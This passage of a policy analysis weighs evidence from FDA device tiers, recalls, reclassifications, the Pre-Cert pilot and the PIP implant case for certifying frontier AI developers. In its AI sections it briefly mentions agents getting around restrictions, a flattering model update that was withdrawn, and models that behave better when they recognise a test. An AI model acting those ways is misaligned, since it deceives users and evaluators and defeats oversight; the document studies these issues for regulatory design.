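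Dubin and colleagues also estimated hazard ratios, to allow for time on the market. A device cleared in January 2008 had 12 years in which its maker might recall it, while one cleared in December 2017 had only two. A hazard is the rate at which devices that have never been recalled get their first recall. The hazard ratio was 2.74 (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44), so if an approved device and a cleared device had both gone three years without a recall, the approved one was 2.74 times as likely to have its first recall in the following month. For Class I recalls the ratio was 7.30, with a much wider interval of 4.39 to 12.13 because only 16 approved devices had a Class I recall.

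In contrast, a 2016 study of orthopedic devices had found that cleared devices were 11.5 times as likely as approved ones to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues point out that it covered recalls by only 20 companies and assigned all of a company's devices to one specialty. They also suspect that it counted supplements, which are FDA-approved changes to an approved device, as new devices. This can make approved devices look very safe. Another research team counted nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years and put the chance of a Class I recall at 0.45%, which would be about 27 recalls. With 310 devices instead, the same 27 recalls would give a rate of nearly 9%.

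Dubin and colleagues followed FDA's practice and counted an approved device and all its supplements as one device. This may tilt the comparison the other way, because a significant change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k) and so counts as another device. If two products each go through four versions and only the last is recalled, the approved product counts as one device with one recall, a rate of 100%, while the cleared product counts as four devices with one recall, a rate of 25%. Nobody has estimated how much of the gap comes from this. It could plausibly account for a good part of the 2.74, but is less likely to explain the 7.30.

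### Why neither result measures the effect of a tier

Suppose an implant would have a 20% chance of being recalled without review before sale, and strict review halves that to 10%. A simple monitor that gets a lighter review has a 2% chance. The implant is still five times as likely to be recalled as the monitor, even though strict review prevented half of its recalls.

A researcher who saw only the final rates could not work out what the review had done. All three of these invented cases would produce the same comparison:

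| Implant's risk without review | Effect of strict review | Implant's risk with review | Compared with a monitor at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Prevents three-quarters of recalls | 10% | Five times as high |
| 20% | Prevents half | 10% | Five times as high |
| 10% | Prevents none | 10% | Five times as high |

Dubin and colleagues accounted for medical specialty in their main comparison, which helps a little. But a pacemaker is far more dangerous than a blood pressure cuff, and both are cardiovascular devices. A better test would compare recalls of the same type of device under lighter and stricter review, which is possible when FDA moves a type to another class.

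Even a perfect comparison of cleared and approved devices would not measure the effect of design controls, which apply to both. Researchers would have to compare similar devices from before and after the controls took effect in 1997, or compare low-risk devices that are subject to the controls with similar ones that are not.

### Recalls among the highest-risk devices

Comparing approved devices with one another removes some of the difference in initial risk. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that FDA approved from 2014 through 2023. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 68 of them (35.2%) had a serious recall by July 2025 and 20 (10.4%) had at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall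 was 2.6 years, while the trials behind the approvals had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

Very little that FDA could have known before approval predicted which devices would have a serious recall. Devices that support or sustain life were more likely to have one than other devices (46.7% against 30.1%), but most features of the devices, the trials and the review made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that premarket evaluation alone is a limited guide to later safety.

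Class I recalls did vary with the type of trial. They affected 33.3% of devices tested without a control group, 12.4% of those compared with patients from another time, and 6.3% of those with a control group in the same trial. This fits the idea that stronger evidence keeps dangerous devices off the market. However, FDA may accept weaker trials mainly for devices that treat very sick patients, and 20 devices are too few to compare three groups with much confidence. The researchers also tested many features, and some will look important by chance.

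Most of the recalls (71.7%) had causes that arose before the device went on sale. Problems with design or selection were the most common cause, at 37.2%. These faults got past both the company's own design controls and FDA's strictest review. The figures cannot show how many other faults those controls and that review caught.

These figures can't be compared with FDA's finding from the 1980s that design caused about 44% of the problems that led to recalls, because the categories have changed too much. FDA now chooses among 44 possible causes, some of which overlap, such as "device design" and "component design".

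Changes after approval are another warning sign. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 approved devices and their 10,776 supplements, which are applications to change an approved device. Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. For example, two brands of defibrillator lead, the wire that connects the defibrillator to the heart, reached the market as supplements to products approved in the mid-1990s. Their makers recalled them in 2007 and 2011, after doctors had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients.

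The supplements may not cause most of the extra recalls. Heavy use of a device could give its maker more reasons to improve it and more chances to discover faults. About two-thirds of the supplements changed only how a company made the device. The riskiest kind of supplement, the only one that requires clinical data, had no separate link to recalls once the researchers allowed for the total number of changes. They suggest that the clinical data may have offered some protection. But only 132 of the 10,776 supplements were of this kind, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

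FDA has also given some promising devices priority review. Mezher (2020), in *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds*, describes an analysis of 230 high-risk devices approved from 2005 to 2015. Of the 29 devices with priority review, 18 (62.1%) were later recalled, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Because the priority-review group was so small, three more or fewer recalls would change its rate by about ten percentage points.

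Rushed review by FDA is an unlikely explanation. Priority reviews took a median of 21 months, compared with 14 for standard reviews, because priority devices tended to be more complex and to raise new scientific questions. The priority devices may simply have been riskier, and such differences in risk also complicate comparisons between tiers.

The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program has replaced priority review. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that 17 of the program's 160 authorized devices had been recalled by mid-2025, one of them in a Class I recall. It is too early to tell whether that rate is high.

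### Medical devices that use AI

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices have come through the 510(k) route, which does not require tests on patients. Some companies do such tests anyway, so researchers can compare devices with and without clinical evidence, mostly within a single tier.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled by November 2024. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common reason for a recall was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

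*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a weaker link. The raw difference was again large, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other features removed much of that difference. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Devices with missing information about studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, but the 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

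Whether a product included hardware mattered more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that software is safer, because companies can often fix it with a routine update, and Lee and colleagues note that they could not count updates not labeled as recalls.

The two studies modestly support the idea that clinical testing prevents some recalls of AI devices. Still, *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* attributes half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software.

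### What a recall measures

The number of recalls depends on how carefully manufacturers look for faults as well as on how many faults there are. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of the 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). FDA has used its power to order a recall only four times, most recently in 1992.

In 2023, an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blankets for hypothermia patients had overheated and burned people's skin. The law required the company to report the burns, but it had not done so and had no proper procedure for reporting them. It started a recall in December 2024. If the inspector had not visited, the blankets might still have no reported burns or recalls.

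Changes in reporting can greatly affect recall totals. FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* shows that annual recalls rose from 604 in fiscal year 2003 to 1,190 in fiscal year 2012. More than half of the increase came from companies that inspectors had cited for failing to report or document corrections and removals, although these were fewer than 2% of registered firms. Radiology device recalls also rose, from just over 100 a year to about 250, after the press and FDA began paying attention to unnecessary radiation. Without those two groups, the increase was 27% instead of 97%. FDA saw the rise as good news because it believed companies were finding and reporting more of their faults.

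The same effect could make the strictest tier look worse. FDA often requires makers of approved devices to keep studying them after sale. In the research by Mooghali and colleagues, 40.0% of devices with such a requirement had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of those without one. This is probably partly because FDA chose the more worrying devices for further study and partly because the studies uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

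Managers also have a lot of discretion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects, study suggests* describes an experiment in which 167 managers at a large device company were less likely to recall a product if a doctor could spot the defect before using it. In fiscal year 2012, FDA's local offices learned of recalls an average of 99 days after companies knew they were needed. Reports of injuries and malfunctions can be late too. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* describes a study of 4.4 million reports in which 13.6% missed the deadline, more than two-thirds of those by months.

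Some harmful products are never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall. FDA issued warnings about power morcellators, surgical tools that can spread cancerous cells inside the body, but no recall followed. Recall classes are also an imperfect measure of severity. Dubin and colleagues argue that a metal hip implant with a Class II recall did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall. But the classes do partly reflect severity. According to FDA's report, companies had reports of deaths in 25% of Class I recalls, compared with 1% of a matched group of Class II recalls.

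### What would count as a recall of an AI model

Most of FDA's definition of a recall could apply to AI models with some adjustment. The requirement that the product violate the law would be the hardest to adapt, because few laws set a safety standard that a model itself could violate.

A regulator could replace that requirement with a level of harm. A recall would then be any case in which a developer withdraws or corrects a released model because the model has caused, or could cause, harm above that level. Corrections would include retraining the model, tightening a filter or removing a tool. Routine upgrades and the retirement of old models would not count. The regulator would need to judge each change by the reason for it, since a developer could otherwise describe every correction as a routine upgrade.

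Applying this definition to cases that developers have made public gives mixed results:

| Case | A recall? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering | Yes, if the harm was serious enough | The update was already in public use |
| OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | The public never had the model |
| Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on government orders in June 2026 | Only if a fault in the models was the reason | The government can restrict a model for other reasons |
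| Anthropic built tools to block the unintended actions it had found in tests and internal use | Unclear | Some of the models were on sale, but the company's own use of them caused the trouble |

The last case suggests that the definition should also cover models a company uses internally. Otherwise it would miss a developer like the hypothetical Cedar, which has never released its most dangerous model. A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights have been published, so a recall would be little more than a notice.

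Incident reports could fill some of these gaps, because they record what went wrong whether or not the developer fixes it. State laws already require them for the most serious incidents. A false tip to a police website would probably fall below that threshold, so a certifier would need a way to collect reports of less serious incidents too. It would also need to know how much people used each model, because ten incidents in a million tasks would be much more worrying than ten in a billion.

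Even with good reports, researchers would struggle to tell whether stricter tiers worked. Suppose strict review cut the share of models with a recall from 20% to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Frontier developers would take years to release that many, and by then the newest models might have little in common with the first.

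A certifier should also not reward developers for having few recalls, since the easiest way to have few is to stop looking for faults. It could instead measure how long a developer takes to discover a problem and tell the people affected.

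## What happened to safety when the rules changed?

A change in the rules for one kind of device is better evidence of what regulation does than a comparison between tiers. When FDA moved soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, the lenses already on sale stayed the same, so a later change in injuries is more likely to reflect the lighter review.

A change in injury reports after a device type is reclassified could still have another cause, so researchers also need a comparison group. Suppose reports for the reclassified type rose from 10 a year to 14, while reports for similar types that stayed in their class rose from 10 to 12. Something other than the rule probably explains two of the four extra reports, which leaves an estimated effect of two reports a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount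 if the rule had stayed the same. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed the same trend before the rule changed.

### FDA's reclassifications from 1980 to 2015

Rogers applied this method to device types that FDA reclassified between 1980 and 2015. The December 2025 version of his paper covers 12 types that FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including spinal fusion devices and digital mammography systems. It also covers about 120 lower-risk types, such as hospital beds, that he counts as moving from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998. He excluded Class III types that companies had asked FDA to move. Patent filings for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, so the companies may have petitioned when they already had new products in mind.

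Rogers used three control groups. His preferred one matched each reclassified device type with the two never-reclassified types whose records over the previous five years were most similar. Another was devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. The third was types that FDA reclassified after the period he studied, since these were probably borderline cases too. He made a separate comparison for each reclassified type and then "stacked" the comparisons into one analysis, so that a type FDA had already moved never served as a control for another.

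The table shows his results with the preferred controls, as yearly averages for each device type. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals based on his standard errors.

| Outcome | Before a move from III to II | Change afterwards | Before a move from II to I | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 (1.7 to 21.5) | 16.5 | +10.4 (−4.1 to 24.8) |
| New devices submitted to FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 (1.4 to 4.6) | No data | No data |
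| Hospitalizations | 0.25 | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.3) | 0.14 | −1.8 (−3.3 to −0.2) |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 (−0.6 to 1.9) | 0.07 | −0.7 (−1.3 to 0.0) |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (−0.1 to 1.9) | 0.21 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

After medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. Submissions from the companies with the least FDA experience rose by roughly 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

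Rogers concludes that serious adverse events as a whole did not rise significantly after these moves. But he estimates about three extra hospitalizations a year with each of the three control groups. That increase was statistically significant only with his preferred group, because 12 device types are too few for a precise estimate. With a different estimation method, it was significant with all three. In a separate cost-benefit analysis, he puts the increase at 2.4 hospitalizations (−0.1 to 4.9) and 1.1 deaths (−0.3 to 2.4) a year. These ranges are compatible with no harm, but also with a serious problem. Rogers acknowledged in a heading in his earlier slides that such moves "may decrease product safety".

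Some of the increase may reflect wider use. If companies submit four new devices a year instead of one, more patients will probably receive them, and injuries can rise even if no device has become more dangerous. Rogers could not adjust for this because he could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures in insurance records.

Rogers still estimates that the moves were worthwhile. If each life is valued at $10 million, the extra deaths, plus a small amount for hospital stays, would cost about $10.9 million a year for each device type, while the additional patents would be worth about $32 million. The patent figure is the less certain of the two. He assumes that 80% of a patent's market value comes at the expense of other companies and counts the other 20% as a gain to society.

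### Whether the improvement was real

Serious events fell after device types moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% and deaths by 40% to 70%, though the estimates for deaths are less certain. In his cost-benefit calculation, each device type had 2.1 fewer hospitalizations (0.9 to 3.3) and 0.43 fewer deaths (0.16 to 0.7) a year.

The reduction of about two hospitalizations a year is larger than the starting point of 0.14 because Rogers measures it against what he thinks would have happened without the move. This implies that reports would otherwise have risen to between two and three a year.

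They might have done so because FDA changed what it collected. Fiedler points out in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, that FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE, began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the Class II types were moving. Before then, the counts were so low that checking for matching trends would have revealed little.

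This could create a false improvement. Suppose a reclassified type causes two hospitalizations a year and its control causes four, both before and after the move. If the database at first captures only 5% of them, it will show 0.1 and 0.2 a year. Once it captures all of them, it will show 2 and 4. Reports will have risen by 1.9 for the reclassified type and by 3.8 for the control, so the estimated effect of the move is 1.9 fewer hospitalizations a year, even though the true rates did not change.

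Three checks by Rogers make it less likely that reporting explains the whole improvement. Serious events still fell when he excluded manufacturers' reports, which caused the jump in coverage. They also fell among the 15 types for which he could adjust for the number of procedures. Hospitalizations fell by about 77% in a version of his analysis that compares percentage changes, which avoids the problem in the example above. These checks are weaker evidence of the improvement's size, since percentages calculated from 0.14 reports a year are unstable. His earlier slides put the fall in severe events at only 25%, though that figure covered a broader set of outcomes.

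Recalls are a useful second measure because they require a fault in the product, while an adverse event report may describe an injury that the device did not cause. About seven years after reclassification, recalls of the reclassified device types began to fall below those of the control group, and the gap grew to about half a recall a year for each type, or roughly 50%. But the recall data start in 2000, after the main reclassifications, so they can't be used to check whether the two groups had similar recall rates beforehand.

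### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers's main explanation for the improvement is that companies became easier to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval preempts, or overrides, many claims under state law. An injured patient therefore often can't sue the maker of an approved device for designing it badly. Rogers calls this protection a compliance defense, because a company can answer a lawsuit by showing that it met FDA's requirements. In the early 1990s, courts often gave similar protection to devices with 510(k) clearance, but Class I devices had no such protection.

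A company whose device moved from Class II to Class I no longer faced FDA review but could lose much more in court, so it had a stronger reason to prevent injuries. Companies whose devices moved from Class III to Class II generally kept their legal protection, which could explain why those devices did not become safer.

The largest companies responded most, as this theory predicts, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying a large award. Among the largest third of publicly traded companies, the chance of having at least one patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150% after the moves. Serious adverse events fell less for smaller companies than for larger ones.

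The timing doesn't fit the theory well, however. The Supreme Court weakened the protection for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, the same year as the first large group of moves. Companies whose devices stayed in Class II also became easier to sue, so they should have had some of the same incentive to improve.

Rogers tested the theory on a 2015 change, when FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 Class II device types, most of which already had little protection from lawsuits. Serious adverse events did not change significantly, and neither did recalls over as much as eight years. Rogers takes this as evidence that greater exposure to lawsuits caused the earlier improvement. The result would also fit Fiedler's explanation, because the database did not expand in 2015 as it had in 1996. Under either explanation, it is the best evidence that FDA can stop reviewing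 some familiar devices without a noticeable loss of safety.

Following the quality rule gives a company much less protection in court than premarket approval does. FDA wrote into its 1996 regulation that the rule does not preempt remedies under state law, so a manufacturer can follow every step of design controls and still lose a lawsuit over the design. FDA reasoned that the quality requirements are general, while preemption usually depends on a requirement for a specific device.

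### Older and newer devices

Rogers also found that lighter review worked better for older technologies. Early in a technology's life, companies and regulators are still discovering how it fails, so they can learn a lot from testing before sale. Later, they know the common faults and can write standards to prevent them.

He dated each device type from its earliest clinical study, patent or FDA submission, then compared its age at reclassification with the change in its safety. He measured safety by the share of adverse event reports that were serious, which depends less on how many people use a device than a count of reports does. That share tended to rise when FDA moved young types to a lower class and fall when it moved old ones. The cutoff was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. He estimated that more than 80% of current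 Class III types and 25% of Class II types are past those ages.

These ages are rough guides. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, including some that companies had petitioned to move. On the fitted line, moving a 10-year-old type would raise the serious share by about 10 percentage points, and this effect shrinks by about half a point with each additional year of age. For moves from Class II to Class I, the effect changes by only 0.03 points a year, so slightly different data could shift the age at which the line crosses zero by decades in either direction.

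The larger difficulty is that FDA chose which types to move. For the 1998 changes, it moved only types with well-understood characteristics and no recent reported deaths. Fiedler thinks the results for moves from Class III to Class II probably do not apply to other Class III devices, which have very different profiles. He also has some doubts about the results for moves from Class II to Class I, because FDA must have had reasons for originally classifying those types differently from their matched controls. Rogers acknowledges that his estimates apply to the lower-risk types within each class.

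Rogers has become more cautious about how far the findings extend. In a 2023 research brief for the Cato Institute, he suggested that the benefits might apply to about 2,500 current Class II types and be worth up to $55 billion a year. The 2025 version instead recommends moving types that have been on the market long enough.

### What the 1996 rule did

Most of Rogers's findings concern premarket review and lawsuits. Design controls apply in both Class II and Class III, so researchers can't learn what the controls achieve from moves between those classes.

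Moves to Class I are only slightly more informative. Device types that FDA moved in 1996 mostly avoided design controls, which took effect the next year, and their safety did not worsen relative to the comparison group. But they lost 510(k) review and legal protection at about the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. The 1998 action exempted certain Class II devices from 510(k) review but not, by itself, from design controls.

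FDA planned to review design controls partway through their first year. It would read the inspection reports from June to December 1997, look for requirements that manufacturers misunderstood, and hold a public meeting in early 1998. FDA said it would consider even major changes to the rule. The review was a sensible way to find confusing requirements, but six months of inspections could not show whether the controls prevented injuries, because many devices designed under them would not yet have been on sale.

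Class I devices that run on software would be good candidates for a before-and-after study, since researchers could compare them with the many Class I devices that are exempt from design controls. Isolating the effect of the controls would still be difficult. Some companies had adopted similar practices years earlier to meet international standards, and FDA did not enforce the controls until June 1998. The same regulation also introduced new requirements for purchasing and for correcting faults, which could have prevented some of the same injuries. And MAUDE began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, so the adverse event data changed around the same time as the rules.

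Comparing the share of recalls caused by design then and now would not solve these problems. FDA's 44% from the 1980s and the recent 37% from Mooghali and colleagues cover different devices and use different categories of cause. Even shares measured consistently could mislead. If a new rule halved recalls of every kind, 44 design recalls out of 100 would become 22 out of 50, which is still 44%. The share could also fall because factories had become more careless and caused more of the other recalls. Researchers would need the number of design-related recalls per device on the market, counted in the same way before and after the rule changed.

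### Devices approved first in Europe

Europe and the United States have often reviewed the same device under different rules, which allows another kind of comparison. Europe's private certifiers traditionally checked only that high-risk devices were safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, so companies could usually sell them in Europe sooner.

A 2016 *BMJ* study by Hwang and colleagues followed 309 devices approved in Europe, 206 of which also had US approval. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Safety Issues Compared for Devices First Approved in Europe* reports that 27% of the devices approved first in Europe (62 of 232) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States (11 of 77). The adjusted hazard ratio was 2.9 (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 6.2). The researchers concluded that products introduced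 earlier in their development are more likely to increase the risk of harm, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016).

This is better evidence for strict review than most comparisons between US tiers, because it covers devices that one regulator or the other let onto the market sooner. But companies chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their most experimental products to Europe. The European group also includes 103 devices without US approval. Some may have been too risky for FDA, and others may not have justified the cost of applying. The study also found that companies had published the results of the main trials for only 49% of the major innovations (37 of 75), so doctors often had little evidence to judge them by.

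Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of 10 months later. In return, Americans had better evidence. Companies had published a trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, compared with 20% of the stents sold only in Europe. Those trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only ones.

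To test whether the extra evidence was useful, Grennan and Town studied stents that were on sale in Europe while still in American trials. As the trials went on, European doctors used those stents more, and usage varied less from month to month. Neither happened with stents that had no American trials. Doctors seem to have learned from the trials but hardly at all from routine use, since nobody systematically recorded how patients with each stent fared.

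They used an economic model to weigh this learning against delay, testing costs and products that never reach the market. By their estimate, Europe should have required 16 or 17 more months of trials, which would have increased the total benefit to patients and companies by about 4% to 6%. US requirements were close to the model's optimum. If ordinary use after sale could teach doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15% to 18%. So there is a good case for collecting better data after release as well as before it.

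In Grennan and Town's model, the best amount of testing depended on how much doctors already knew about new stents. Halving the uncertainty made extra trials almost worthless, while doubling it made 18 or 19 more months of trials the best policy, with about twice the benefit. Rogers used a different method but reached a similar conclusion about mature technologies.

The best policy in the model also depended on how informative trials were. With uncertainty at its original level, little or no extra testing was worthwhile if doctors learned only a fifth as much from each month of trials. These results concern evidence of effectiveness, because both regulators already required evidence of safety. In a blog post for LSE, Grennan and Town advised caution in drawing broader conclusions from stents.

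### Where frontier models fall

General-purpose language models are less than ten years old, far below either of Rogers's age thresholds. Age is only a proxy for knowledge of how a product fails, but frontier models' failures are also not yet well understood. In 2026, developers were still discovering new ways that agents had got around restrictions, often months after it happened. Each new generation can also bring new abilities, and with them new kinds of failure.

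People who want approval before release, such as Hinton and Amodei, can therefore argue that early testing is most valuable for technologies like frontier AI. The stent results support this argument only if AI tests are informative. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual, its testers learn less than doctors learn from a stent trial. If AI tests are that weak, requiring more of them would add delay without much safety, and improving them should come first.

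Safety seems to have improved when device companies lost their legal protection, which is some evidence for relying on liability. But the improvement came in familiar, low-risk devices, and mainly at companies large enough to pay for the harm they caused. Even a large AI developer might be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety, but Lorica's doubts about pricing such insurance for AI would still apply.

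Rogers's findings also raise a problem for Ball's plan, which would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. His explanation implies that such protection can make companies less careful unless the requirements for certification are strict enough. A legislature could avoid this by treating certification the way FDA treats its quality rule, as a duty that gives no special protection in court.

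The device record suggests that supporters of tiers should start with strict review and relax it as evidence builds up. The invented developer Alder, whose model is 18 months behind the state of the art, might qualify for a lower tier once the model's weaknesses were well known. But FDA had decades to learn about contact lenses and vascular grafts, while AI developers replace their best models within months. A regulator could use experience with one generation of models to relax the rules for the next only where the two were likely to fail in the same ways.

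## Can certifying a company replace checking its products?

Device regulators have had discouraging results when they relaxed checks for companies they trust, rather than only for types of product they know. FDA spent five years testing a plan to certify software companies and let them skip some product reviews, then concluded that appraising a company could not replace all reviews of its products. In Europe, a private certifier repeatedly approved the quality system of a breast implant maker that was using unapproved silicone. Certifying AI developers could still shorten the review of their models, but only if the certificate is much harder to keep than the implant maker's.

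### FDA's Precertification pilot

Makers of medical software may update their products every few weeks, which fits poorly with a 1976 law written for hardware. In July 2017, FDA launched a pilot program called Pre-Cert to see whether it could review the developer first and only then the product. More than 100 companies were interested, and FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because an agency needs White House approval to collect identical information from ten or more companies.

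FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes how the finished scheme would have worked. Appraisers would spend two to five days with a company, looking for evidence of five principles that included product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. They would examine 12 areas of its work, including requirements, verification and change control, which come from design controls, and leadership and openness, which go beyond them. Each company would choose its own performance measures, such as how often old bugs returned after an update.

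FDA planned two levels of certificate. Level 1 was for excellent companies with little or no record of selling medical software, and Level 2 for those with a proven record. The level and the risk of the software would together determine the review:

- For the lowest-risk software, companies at either level would have skipped review before sale.
- For software of intermediate risk, Level 2 companies would have skipped some reviews that Level 1 companies still needed.
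- For software that diagnoses or treats critical conditions, companies at both levels would have needed a shortened review of the first version and of major changes, but not of minor ones.

A higher Pre-Cert level meant that FDA trusted the company more and would check it less. Under the tiers proposed for AI developers, a company would instead enter a higher tier by becoming more dangerous. A scheme could rate both trust and danger, but it would have to keep the two ratings separate, or a developer with a good record and a very dangerous model might get a light review.

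FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, explains that the agency stopped because the approach was impractical without new legislation. Under existing law, FDA could formally try it only on De Novo requests, the route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, so few products qualified. Any special controls FDA wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to later devices that claimed equivalence to it, including those from companies outside the pilot. FDA also could not require participants to provide information beyond what the law already required. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

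Congress could remove those obstacles, but the other problems the pilot found would be harder to fix through legislation. FDA staff reexamined past submissions with a summary of the company's appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. Either a bare statement that the company was certified or a detailed report could work, but a high-level summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Readers of a heavily redacted AI audit may have the same trouble. The early appraisals also lacked criteria fixed in advance, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

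FDA found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It thought product reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices, and a new frontier model is likely to be both. The pilot was too small to prove that company certificates fail, but FDA wanted the idea to work and had cooperative companies to test it on, so its caution is some evidence against relying on certificates alone. FDA still thought a good appraisal could shorten product reviews by covering the practices shared across a company's products once, rather than in every review.

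### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, began using an unapproved silicone gel in its breast implants in October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The implants were at risk of rupturing early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected.

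PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German "notified body", meaning a private organization authorized under EU rules to certify devices. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After silicone implants moved into Europe's highest-risk class, TÜV also examined the design file, which specified an approved gel made by Nusil, and certified the design in 2004 and 2009. However, TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) confirms that TÜV never tested any of the implants.

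The best clue was in PIP's purchasing records. In 2004, the company bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and auditors told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of such an audit. Anyone who had compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made would have had reason to ask questions.

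TÜV pointed to more than a dozen on-site audits and 10,000 pages of documents, according to Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*. But much of that paperwork came from PIP, which was lying. TÜV had better arguments too. PIP systematically hid the evidence, and courts convicted its managers of defrauding TÜV as well as patients. TÜV also told the French court that PIP bought many materials for many products, so matching gel to implants would have meant sorting through its orders and allowing for old stock. That fairly describes the work in an ordinary year, but it is less convincing for a year with no gel purchases.

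Courts disagreed about whether TÜV was to blame. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left liability to national law. According to TÜV Rheinland, German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected them.

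French courts were harsher. In January 2017, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of about 20,000 plaintiffs, about €60 million in total. In 2021, an appeal court upheld TÜV's liability but rejected the claims of 6,205 women whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May 2023, the Cour de cassation agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. But it overturned part of the ruling because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for the whole period from 2001 while also finding that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. It sent the case to another appeal court, in Lyon.

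TÜV could have made unannounced visits, but no rule required them. In September 2013, the European Commission told certifiers to conduct random unannounced factory audits and check for substituted raw materials, as Medical Xpress (2013) reported. But the Commission's December 2025 proposal would allow unannounced audits only "for cause", make routine audits less frequent and allow more of them to be remote, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025).

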